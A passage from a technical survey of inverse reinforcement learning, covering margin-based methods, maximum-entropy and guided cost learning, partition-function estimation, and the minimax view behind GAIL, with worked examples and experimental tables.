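Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards for a related task, in which a person answers questions instead of demonstrating. For example, the program might ask the commuter whether she would rather drive for 18 minutes with 2 stops or for 14 minutes with 9. Her answer puts the true weights on one side of a flat boundary, as her choice of route did. The program keeps the region of weights consistent with every answer so far and designs the next question so that its boundary passes through the region's centre. For $n$ features, the number of questions grows like $n\log\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is $n$ times the size of the initial region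 divided by the desired precision. With five features and a precision of one part in a hundred, $n\log\kappa$ is about 31.

This method needs a linear reward. With a neural reward, an answer would not cut the space of weights along a flat boundary, and the remaining region would have no useful centre. Shi and Knox also value linear rewards because people can read them. Their procedure helps a designer list the features by repeatedly asking why each objective matters and then choosing measurable quantities to represent the answers.

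However, they report no experiments, and the procedure assumes that a short list of measurable outcomes captures what people want. It also makes no allowance for mistakes, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights from the region. Both papers make a good case for their methods on problems that are small or easy to describe in words, but neither offers a way to learn a reward from camera images.

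### Margins over sampled trajectories

The most direct test of whether margins suit deep learning comes from self-driving cars. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2021) describes a system first presented in 2019. A deep convolutional network takes laser scans and a detailed map as input. It outputs a cost for every position around the car at each of seven moments over the next three seconds, about two million numbers in all. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of the positions it passes through.

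Finding the lowest-cost trajectory that a car can physically follow is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The planner therefore samples many trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Half of the samples are straight lines, a quarter are circular arcs, and a quarter are the curves a car follows when its steering wheel turns at a steady rate. The car's acceleration is constant along each trajectory.

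Training uses the same idea. For every recorded drive, the program samples $N$ alternatives and computes the loss

$$\max_{1\le i\le N}\ \sum_t\max\big(0,\ \hat c^{\,t}-c_i^{\,t}+d_i^{\,t}+v_i^{\,t}\big).$$

Here $\hat c^{\,t}$ is the cost of the human driver's position at time $t$, and $c_i^{\,t}$ is the cost of the position on alternative $i$. The required margin grows with the distance $d_i^{\,t}$ between the two positions, and $v_i^{\,t}$ adds a fixed amount whenever the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle.

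Zeng and colleagues' method is Maximum Margin Planning with a random sample of trajectories in place of the planner and a separate margin at each time step. The loss is convex in the costs, and as in LEARCH, following its gradient lowers the cost where the human drove and raises it along the worst alternative. LEARCH fits a new regressor to these corrections and adds it to the old ones. Zeng and colleagues instead backpropagate them through a single network to adjust its weights. The loss is not convex in those weights, but the model stays the same size.

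They trained the network on 5,000 recorded scenarios and tested it on another 1,000. The table shows how each planner's trajectories compared with the recordings after three seconds.

| Planner | Distance from human's position (m) | Collisions (%) | Crossed a solid yellow line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural cost with margin loss | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |
| Network trained to copy the driver | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
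| Same samples, hand-written cost | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Follow the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |

The copying network stayed closer to the human's route but collided more than twice as often. The planner with the hand-written cost used the same sampling procedure, so its higher collision rate shows the value of the learned costs. Much of that value came from the extra margin for breaking rules, without which the neural planner's collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.40%. The demonstrations alone had not taught the network enough about collisions. The test is limited because other drivers in a recording cannot react to the planned trajectory.

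Sampling leaves out every constraint that involves a trajectory not in the sample. This can happen by chance. If one alternative in a thousand violates its margin, a sample of 1,000 misses all such alternatives 37% of the time, although repeated sampling during training gives more chances to find them. Other constraints are always left out, because every sampled trajectory has constant acceleration and only the first three seconds count. For example, no sample contains a car that brakes and then speeds up again. Finley and Joachims call this an undergenerating search, the kind that led to their worst results.

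The omissions do less harm with this planner than they could, because the car also chooses from samples. It will never drive a trajectory that the sampler can't produce, so the cost of that trajectory doesn't matter. It would matter if someone used the learned costs with a different planner, and people often learn a reward so that they can reuse it in this way.

The claim in CS 285 that margin methods are ill suited to deep learning is too strong if it is about the loss. Zeng and colleagues trained a large network on a margin loss from real driving data, without a constrained solver, and it had fewer collisions than the alternatives they tried. But they could do this because plausible three-second drives are easy to sample. For a robot learning to walk, almost every random sequence of movements ends in a fall. Even a very crude reward would rank the expert far above all of them, so the network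 would learn little. To find a sequence nearly as good as the expert's, the robot would have to learn to walk first, which brings back the inner problem.

Later driving systems still compared the expert's trajectory with a list of alternatives, but relied less on the margin. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), which learns its cost map from cameras, replaced the margin loss with classification. It assigns higher probabilities to the lower-cost trajectories in a fixed set of templates, and trains the network to make the expert's trajectory probable. The designer no longer has to choose the size of each margin. *QuAD* (2024) kept the margin loss but used it only to adjust the weights that combine a trajectory's different costs. Before this step, a neural network learns to predict which parts of the road will be occupied and is then frozen. As in the 2006 approach, the features are fixed and the weights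 are learned, but here a deep network supplies the features.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A program can also get its alternatives from the demonstrations themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a neural reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, none of which has to be good. Each pair gives one constraint, which is that the higher-ranked trajectory should have the higher total reward. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, and because this list never changes, the program learns the reward without calling a planner.

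*TROFI* (2025), which applies the method to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, writes out the loss. If $R_j$ is the total reward of the better trajectory and $R_i$ that of the worse one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}} \;=\; \log\big(1+e^{-(R_j-R_i)}\big).$$

This is a smooth version of the hinge loss. It is 0.69 when the two trajectories tie and 0.007 when the better one scores 5 higher. Unlike the hinge loss, it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. With a fixed list and a loss of this kind, T-REX comes closer than other IRL methods to meeting the conditions of Lyu and Li's theorem on margins, though the network would still have to fit every ranking.

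In practice the program compares pieces of trajectories, as in the original method. This gives it many more training examples, but some of the labels will be wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch.

Brown and colleagues report that T-REX was, as far as they knew, the first IRL algorithm to scale to Atari games and clearly outperform the demonstrator without extra knowledge about the reward. Feature matching could not have outperformed the demonstrator, because it aims only to match the demonstrator's performance. T-REX also tolerated a modest number of ranking errors, and it could learn without human rankings from the attempts of another learner that was improving, with later attempts treated as better.

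T-REX lacks constraints on behaviour that no demonstration contains. Once it has learned a reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy that maximises that reward, and this policy may behave in ways that nobody ranked. Maximum Margin Planning would find such a policy during training and add a constraint for it, whereas T-REX relies on the network to generalise correctly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that this can fail even in a problem with one state and three actions. For a certain set of ranked data, every reward that minimises the T-REX loss leads to a policy that falls short of the optimum by at least 1. The paper's own method uses the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, and its error bound for the same data can be arbitrarily small. The counterexample also covers D-REX, a variant that generates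 its own rankings by adding increasing amounts of noise to a copy of the demonstrator.

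## Replacing the constraints with a likelihood

Maximum Margin Planning makes little use of how often the expert takes each route. Maximum-entropy IRL gives every route a probability and fits those probabilities to the expert's frequencies. Ziebart and colleagues derived this method from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many mixtures of routes can have the expert's average features, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than is needed to match those features.

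### From feature matching to maximum likelihood

Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome, so that the expert in effect chooses a whole trajectory $\tau$. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along it and $\mu_E$ the expert's average totals. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over trajectories is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The problem is

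$$\max_p\ -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)=\mu_E,\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)=1.$$

This is a convex problem in $p$. The standard way to solve it is to form the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier in front:

$$\Lambda = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)-\mu_E\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)-1\Big).$$

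At the optimum the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ is zero, so $-\log p(\tau)-1+w\cdot f(\tau)+\eta=0$, and therefore

$$p_w(\tau)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_\tau e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

The multipliers $w$, one for each feature, are now the weights of a linear reward, and $w\cdot f(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. The sum $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the partition function.

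Putting this solution back into the Lagrangian gives the dual problem, which has only $w$ as its unknown:

$$\min_w\ \log Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E.$$

The average log-probability of the demonstrations under the model is $w\cdot\mu_E-\log Z(w)$, which is the dual objective with its sign reversed. Minimising the dual therefore maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. An algorithm can ignore the constraints and maximise this likelihood, which is concave in $w$. At the maximum, the gradient, which is $\mu_E$ minus the model's average features, is zero, so the model's average features match those of the demonstrations.

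If the ring road and the town route are the only routes, a commuter who takes the ring road three times out of four must get a return that is $\log 3$, or 1.10, higher there than on the town route. For a commuter who takes it nineteen times out of twenty, the difference is $\log 19$, or 2.94. The data determine only this difference, so any charges $a$ per minute and $b$ per stop with $7b-4a=1.10$ fit the first commuter equally well. Maximum entropy therefore gives one distribution over routes but not necessarily one reward. For a commuter who never leaves the ring road, the likelihood has no maximum, because a larger difference always fits slightly better. A penalty on large weights solves this.

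Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, in a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes with 22 features and, to save time, considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than every possible one. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for Maximum Margin Planning and 72.4% for the fastest route. The gain over Maximum Margin Planning is modest but statistically significant.

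### Random transitions

For actions with uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in which the probability of an action is proportional to the average of $e^{\text{return}}$ over its outcomes. Suppose the commuter can choose between a road with a return of −2 and a road over a level crossing, where the return is 0 or −4 with equal chances. Both returns average −2, but the average of $e^{\text{return}}$ is 0.135 for the first road and 0.509 for the second, so the model gives her a 79% probability of choosing the crossing. Gleave and Toyer describe a similar bias in methods that maximise the entropy of whole trajectories. That entropy includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

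Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that each action may depend on the past but not on what happens later, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The same Lagrangian argument now gives a policy instead of a distribution over trajectories:

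$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Soft value iteration computes these values by working backwards from the end of the trip. It is ordinary planning with a smooth approximation in place of the maximum over actions. At the level crossing both values of $Q$ are −2, so the model predicts an even split. When every action has only one possible outcome, the causal and original versions agree.

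### One gradient step on three routes

The commuter's three routes are the ring road (18 minutes, 2 stops), the early exit (17 minutes, 4 stops) and the town (14 minutes, 9 stops). She has taken the ring road once, and the starting charge is again 1 per minute and 1 per stop.

| Route | Cost before | Probability before | Expert minus model | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
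| Ring road (expert) | 20 | 0.705 | +0.295 | 19.43 | 0.753 |
| Early exit | 21 | 0.259 | −0.259 | 20.63 | 0.228 |
| Through town | 23 | 0.035 | −0.035 | 23.13 | 0.019 |

The column "expert minus model" shows how often she took each route minus the probability the model gave it, which is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that route's return. The algorithm turns these slopes into a gradient for the charges by comparing the average features of the model's trips with those of hers. The model's trips average 17.60 minutes and 2.76 stops, and hers average 18 minutes and 2 stops. With a step size of 0.1, the charge per minute falls to 0.96 and the charge per stop rises to 1.08.

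The margin method's first step used only the town route, because that route violated its margin most. With the likelihood, every route counts in proportion to its probability, so the early exit has the larger influence and the town route has very little.

### The same gradient with a neural reward

The slopes in the table would be the same if a neural network had produced the three costs. Backpropagation then carries them through the network to the weights. Writing $L$ for the average log-likelihood and $R_\theta(\tau)$ for a trajectory's return under the network, the gradient in the deterministic case is

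$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the model's occupancy measure. Gleave and Toyer show that the causal version has a gradient of the same form. No explicit constraints are involved, and researchers still use this likelihood with new kinds of reward, such as the distance-based rewards in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

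The formula is almost the gradient of Maximum Margin Planning's hinge form, but it uses the average visits over all routes instead of the visits of the single best loss-augmented route. $\log Z$ is at least the highest return and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of routes, so the negative log-likelihood is the hinge objective with a smoothed maximum and no loss term. Backpropagation works for both objectives, but the likelihood is smooth, doesn't need a designer to set margins, and uses the frequencies of the expert's choices.

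But the likelihood is not concave in a network's weights, because averaging the weights of two networks that fit well can give one that fits badly. If the cyclist takes the hill road on three trips out of four and the valley road on the other, her two-unit reward fits these choices equally well with the weights (0.55, −0.55) and (−0.55, 0.55). The average log-likelihood is −0.56 for both, but it falls to −0.69 halfway between them, at (0, 0).

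Feature matching also changes. If training stops where the gradient is zero, the expert and the model have the same average $\nabla_\theta R_\theta$, but these gradients depend on the weights where training stopped. If the cyclist's two weights end up with opposite signs, the model matches her average numbers of climbs and descents. If both end up positive, descents don't affect the reward, and the model has to match only the climbs. With a linear last layer and no weight penalty, the model does match the expert's average totals for the units of the last hidden layer. But the network learns those features during training, and as in Jain and colleagues' method, nothing ensures that they fit the expert's true reward. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the original justification no longer holds for a nonlinear reward, but add that the method still appears to work well in practice.

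### Maximum Entropy Deep IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this gradient to work on grids. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The network computes a reward for every cell from the cell's features.
2. Soft value iteration finds the policy for those rewards.
3. The algorithm starts with all the probability in the starting cell, moves it forward through the policy and the transition probabilities, and adds up the expected visits to each cell.
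4. It subtracts these from the expert's visits.
5. Backpropagation takes the difference in each cell as its error signal and adjusts the weights.

The first benchmark, Objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of one colour and within 2 of another, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and no reward otherwise. The simulated expert took a random action 30% of the time. Linear maximum-entropy IRL could not capture this reward well. Levine, Popović and Koltun's Gaussian process method did well with few demonstrations, and the neural network caught up with more. With more irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more.

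In the second benchmark, Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this reward, because it rises at four blue cells and drops at five. The network clearly outperformed the Gaussian process, which gave inaccurate rewards to those of the 512 possible colour patterns that were missing from the demonstrations.

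Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the hand-made features with raw maps of where the objects were. With these maps, a five-layer convolutional network needed more demonstrations but approached the accuracy it had with the ideal features. The likelihood let the network learn its own features without a constrained solver. But the experiments used synthetic grids with about a thousand states. Every update also needs known transition probabilities and a complete solution of the MDP, so the inner problem takes as much computation as before.

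### The partition function

On a grid, soft value iteration computes the partition function $Z$. Without discounting and with deterministic transitions, the soft value $V$ of the starting state is $\log Z$, so the algorithm doesn't have to list trajectories, though it does have to sweep over every state and action.

A robot arm has no such table. If it sets seven motors 20 times a second for five seconds, a trajectory involves 700 choices. Even with two settings per motor there would be more than $10^{210}$ trajectories, and the real settings are continuous. The robot may also lack a model of what its actions do. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call the partition function the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy methods. Replacing the constraints with a likelihood therefore means computing a total over all trajectories, whereas a margin method needs only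 the best competing one.

Importance sampling can estimate it. If a sampler generates trajectories with known probability density $q(\tau)$, and $c_\theta(\tau)$ is the cost of a trajectory, then

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right]\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory, giving more weight to those it rarely produces. The same weights, normalised to sum to 1, are used to estimate the model's term in the likelihood gradient.

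How well this works depends on the sampler. Subtracting 20 from the starting cost of each of the commuter's three routes keeps the numbers small without changing the probabilities. The true $Z$ is then 1 + 0.37 + 0.05, or 1.42. Suppose each sampled trip has a 90% chance of going through town, a 9% chance of leaving early, and a 1% chance of taking the ring road. A ring-road trip has a weight of 100 and a town trip has a weight of 0.06. In 50 trips, there is a 61% chance that none takes the ring road, which gives an estimate of about 0.4. If one does, the estimate is about 2.4. Reducing the typical error to 10% requires about 5,000 trips. A sampler that takes each route equally often needs about 70, and one that samples in proportion to $e^{-c}$ gets the exact answer from a single trip.

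Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples any such estimate needs. One of their measures of a sampler's quality is the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of the target's probability to the sampler's, taken over the target distribution. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with this divergence. This is a problem for long trajectories because the divergence adds up over time. A divergence of 0.1 at each step comes to 10 after 100 steps, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

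### Guided cost learning

Earlier sampling methods drew trajectories from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning, introduced by Finn and colleagues, instead trains a policy to generate the samples. The policy starts out either random or fitted to the demonstrations. In each round, the robot makes a few attempts with the current policy (five in the simulated tasks). The algorithm updates the cost network using all the attempts so far, then changes the policy slightly to lower its expected cost. The policy's objective also includes an entropy bonus, so if training converges, the policy samples trajectories in proportion to $e^{-c}$, which is ideal for estimating $Z$.

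The robot therefore uses the same attempts to improve its policy and its estimate of the partition function, and it never fully solves the inner problem between cost updates. This alternation between policy and cost updates is closely related to adversarial training.

The attempts come from many successive controllers, so the algorithm computes importance weights by dividing by the average density of all of them. In a simple test with a known answer, leaving out these weights gave trajectories with about the right average but far too much variation, while leaving out the entropy bonus removed all variation.

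With small batches, Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Suppose a batch contains only the early exit and the town route. The network can then keep lowering the cost of the ring road, which raises the demonstration's estimated likelihood without changing the estimate of $Z$. The objective falls without limit, as it frequently did in practice. A margin method that misses a route may instead stop learning too early.

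The cost networks had up to about 16,000 parameters and only 20 to 40 demonstrations to learn from, so Finn and colleagues added two regularisers. With $c_t$ for the cost of the state at time $t$, these are

$$\sum_t\big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t\big[\max(0,\ c_t-c_{t-1}-1)\big]^2.$$

The first penalises sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. Without it, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second applies to demonstrations of tasks with a goal and penalises any step on which the cost rises by more than 1. It is a hinge penalty on an inequality, so it reintroduces a soft constraint into the likelihood method.

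Finn and colleagues then tested the method on a real PR2 robot, which had to put a plate into a slot of a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated both tasks by moving the robot's arm. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, uses the same kind of cost network but a fixed sampler. The table shows the success rates. For pouring, the rate is the share of almonds that landed in the target cup.

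| Task and cost function | Policy learned along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost | Relative entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring, neural | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | not tested | 0% |

The robot needed 90 attempts for the dish rack task. For pouring, it needed 75 attempts with the target cup in one position and 130 with it in another. The result for a cost without hidden layers shows that pouring needed a nonlinear cost, and the failure of relative entropy IRL shows how much the adaptive sampler contributed. A hand-written cost for the dish rack task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

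The 34% is less encouraging, because it means the robot usually failed at pouring when a new policy had only the finished cost to learn from. Finn and colleagues explain that their learned costs tend to be accurate only near the trajectories the sampler visited, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost if necessary. They also tried and failed to learn a cost directly from camera pixels. The pouring robot used visual features that another network had already learned.

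### Recent ways to estimate or avoid the total

Moving from the sampler to the target in stages can reduce the variance. Annealed importance sampling does this by passing each sample through intermediate distributions proportional to $p^{\beta}q^{1-\beta}$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 1. Each distribution overlaps well with the next, so no single step requires a huge correction to the weights. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies this method to a different planning problem. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) combines a related staged method with samplers trained by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and reuses old samples with annealed weights. The combination gave more accurate samples and more stable training than either approach alone.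 It is close to what guided cost learning needs, but it was tested only on artificial distributions and the shapes of a small molecule, so the benefit for IRL is still a guess.

Other researchers replace the total with something easier. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) allows only one reward per goal and trains a network to infer the goal directly from a demonstration. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) replace the total with a handful of trajectories from an optimal-control solver, which plans the best trajectory for the current cost. In their simplest tests, they kept only the latest trajectory. The negative log-likelihood is then the smooth margin loss that T-REX uses for ranked pairs, with the solver's trajectory as the worse of the pair, plus small regularisation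 terms. A simulated point learned to reach its goal in 6 iterations with one obstacle and in 2 iterations with four or five. One of two earlier sampling methods never learned to avoid the obstacles. The costs were linear and the solver knew the dynamics, so the experiment gives little evidence about neural rewards.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural cost and replaces the estimate of $\log Z$ with an upper bound. The loss becomes the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the sampled trajectories, plus terms that do not depend on the weights being updated. It contains no importance weights that could explode. The bound may be very loose, since its constant grows almost as fast as the range of possible log-weights. Maximum Margin Planning's objective reduces to the same difference in average costs when its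 loss term and exact planner are removed.

Their algorithm updates the cost after every new piece of the demonstration and uses both slope and curvature to choose each step. They compared it with guided cost learning and other methods on four simulated control tasks, using one demonstration per task and the same kind of sampler for every method. They averaged the scores over all of training and scaled them so that the expert scores 1.

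| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, recursive updates | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| ML-IRL | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.65 |

Averaging over training favours methods that learn quickly, and the results on MountainCar and HalfCheetah varied widely between runs. ML-IRL also compares the expert's average with the learner's instead of estimating the partition function $Z$, yet it did about as well as guided cost learning. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the recursive updates than from avoiding that estimate.

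## Treating the constraints as a game between reward and policy

Guided cost learning alternates between a policy and a cost because it needs good samples. The constraints themselves lead to the same alternation. Suppose a learner has to do at least as well as the expert under every reward in some set $\mathcal R$, in the hope that her true reward is one of them. That gives one inequality for each reward. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, replaced the whole list with one number, the largest amount by which the expert's return exceeds the learner's under any reward in the set. They then looked for the policy that makes this number smallest:

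$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big].$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the reward $r$, and the term in brackets is the return gap. If the maximum is zero or less, every inequality holds. For linear rewards, the problem is feature matching when the weight vector has length at most 1, and Syed and Schapire's game when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

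Margin methods optimise the same gap in the opposite order. Abbeel and Ng's margin program finds the weights that maximise the expert's lead over her closest competing policy, which is a maximum over rewards of a minimum over policies. In the example of their projection method, the expert was at (2, 2), and the list after the first step contained the policies (0, 0) and (3, 1). The closest mixture of the two was 1.26 away from her, which is also the largest margin that any weights of length 1 can give her over both policies. Maximum Margin Planning solves the same kind of problem, with the loss subtracted from the gap and a penalty on large weights.

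### When the two orders agree

The player that chooses second can respond to the first choice, so the reward-first value is never larger than the policy-first value. Because the gap is linear in the reward values and in the learner's occupancy measure, the minimax theorem makes the two values equal if the possible rewards and occupancy measures each form a convex set and at least one of the sets is closed and bounded. The occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a closed and bounded set, which is convex because the average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights also form a convex set. The rewards that a network of fixed size can compute generally do not, and in that case the two orders can give different policies.

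Suppose a cyclist has three roads home, one uphill, one downhill and one flat. She takes the uphill road on half of her trips, the downhill road on the other half, and never the flat one. The reward is $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w$ between −10 and 10, so it can be positive for climbing or for descending but not for both. The learner also receives the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy IRL.

If the reward is chosen first, the best choice is $w=0.69$ or $w=-0.69$. With $w=0.69$, the learner's best policy climbs half of the time and takes each of the other roads a quarter of the time, including the one she never uses. If the policy is chosen first, it has to do well against both $w=10$ and $w=-10$, and the best one takes the flat road on only 0.3% of trips. The average of these two extreme rewards gives 5 for a climb or a descent and 0 for the flat road. It would lead to that same policy in either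 order, but no single value of $w$ produces this average reward.

The policy-first order gives the better answer here even though the set of rewards is not convex. For a fixed policy, the gap is linear in the reward values, so the worst average of several rewards is no worse than the worst single one. Non-convexity therefore does not harm a policy-first method that finds the worst reward. But finding it is a non-convex problem when the reward is a network, and the game may have no equilibrium between a single reward and a policy. If the reward network has $w=10$, the learner's best response is to climb on nearly every trip. The worst reward is then $w=-10$, so the learner switches to descending on nearly every trip, and the cycle repeats. Smaller updates to both the reward and the policy can reduce this oscillation.

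### Policy gradients against the worst linear reward

Ho and colleagues took such steps with linear rewards. Their method repeats three operations:

1. Run the current policy and record its trips.
2. Compute the worst reward for it, whose weights point from the policy's feature expectations to the expert's.
3. Improve the policy slightly under that reward, using a policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to high returns.

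The worst reward changes with the policy, but the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the gap with the worst reward held fixed. The second operation is a subtraction followed by a rescaling, and Jain and colleagues later combined it with learned features. The method does not use a planner to solve the inner problem, so it does not need a model of the environment.

The plain version of this method was very noisy. A better version used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at every update. In a simulated world of moving targets, the plain version ended with a cost about 228 above the expert's, while the TRPO version ended within 5 of it. The TRPO update is itself a constrained optimisation problem, with only one constraint.

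The method guarantees only a local optimum. On grids with 4,096 states, its policies still performed at least 98% as well as those from Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program, which finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while the linear program averaged 10. It also learned three driving styles from 610 simulated sensor readings, though it drove more slowly than the human in all three (110 km/h instead of 150 in the evasive style).

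Ho and colleagues had left the choice of rewards open. They noted that a set of rewards large enough to distinguish any two occupancy measures would make exact imitation possible.

### How a penalty on the reward determines the distance

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon allowed every reward function and added a penalty $\psi(r)$, called a regulariser, to discourage some of them. IRL then solves

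$$\max_r\ \Big[J_r(\pi_E) - \max_\pi\big(J_r(\pi)+H(\pi)\big) - \psi(r)\Big].$$

Their main result describes the policy that is optimal for the learned reward without mentioning that reward. It is the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, and here it measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid because the occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set and the penalty is convex. The entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so only one policy can be the solution.

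Each penalty leads to a different imitation method.

| Penalty on the reward | What the policy minimises, apart from entropy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero if the occupancy measures are equal, infinite otherwise | Exact matching |
| Zero for linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, infinite for all others | Distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Zero for linear rewards with non-negative weights that sum to 1, infinite for all others | The expert's lead on the learner's worst feature | Syed and Schapire |
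| An average over the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence | GAIL |

With a constant penalty, the learned reward is a list of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, just as the weights in maximum-entropy IRL were multipliers for the features. A policy network would have to satisfy one equality for each pair. The linear methods avoid this, but they may fail to imitate an expert whose reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

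The penalty has to be convex in the reward values, but it need not be convex in the network's weights. Many useful penalties meet this condition, including those of guided cost learning. Restricting the reward to functions that one network can compute usually violates it, because the restriction amounts to a penalty that is zero inside a non-convex set and infinite outside it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise states the swap for an unrestricted set of costs. The theorem therefore describes an ideal version of GAIL, which the practical algorithm approximates with a network.

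### The classifier inside GAIL

For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the search for the worst reward into ordinary classification. It allows only positive rewards, and it is the expert's expected discounted total of

$$r-\log(1-e^{-r}).$$

Write $D=1-e^{-r}$, so that $r=-\log(1-D)$ and $D$ lies between 0 and 1. In the formula for $\psi^*$, the expert's return cancels the first term of the penalty, and what remains is

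$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the objective of a discriminator that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The best discriminator outputs $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. The reward is 1.39 when the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does ($D=0.75$), and 0.29 when the learner visits it three times as often as the expert ($D=0.25$). With the best discriminator, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus a constant. This divergence compares each occupancy measure with the average of the two, and is zero only when the two measures are equal.

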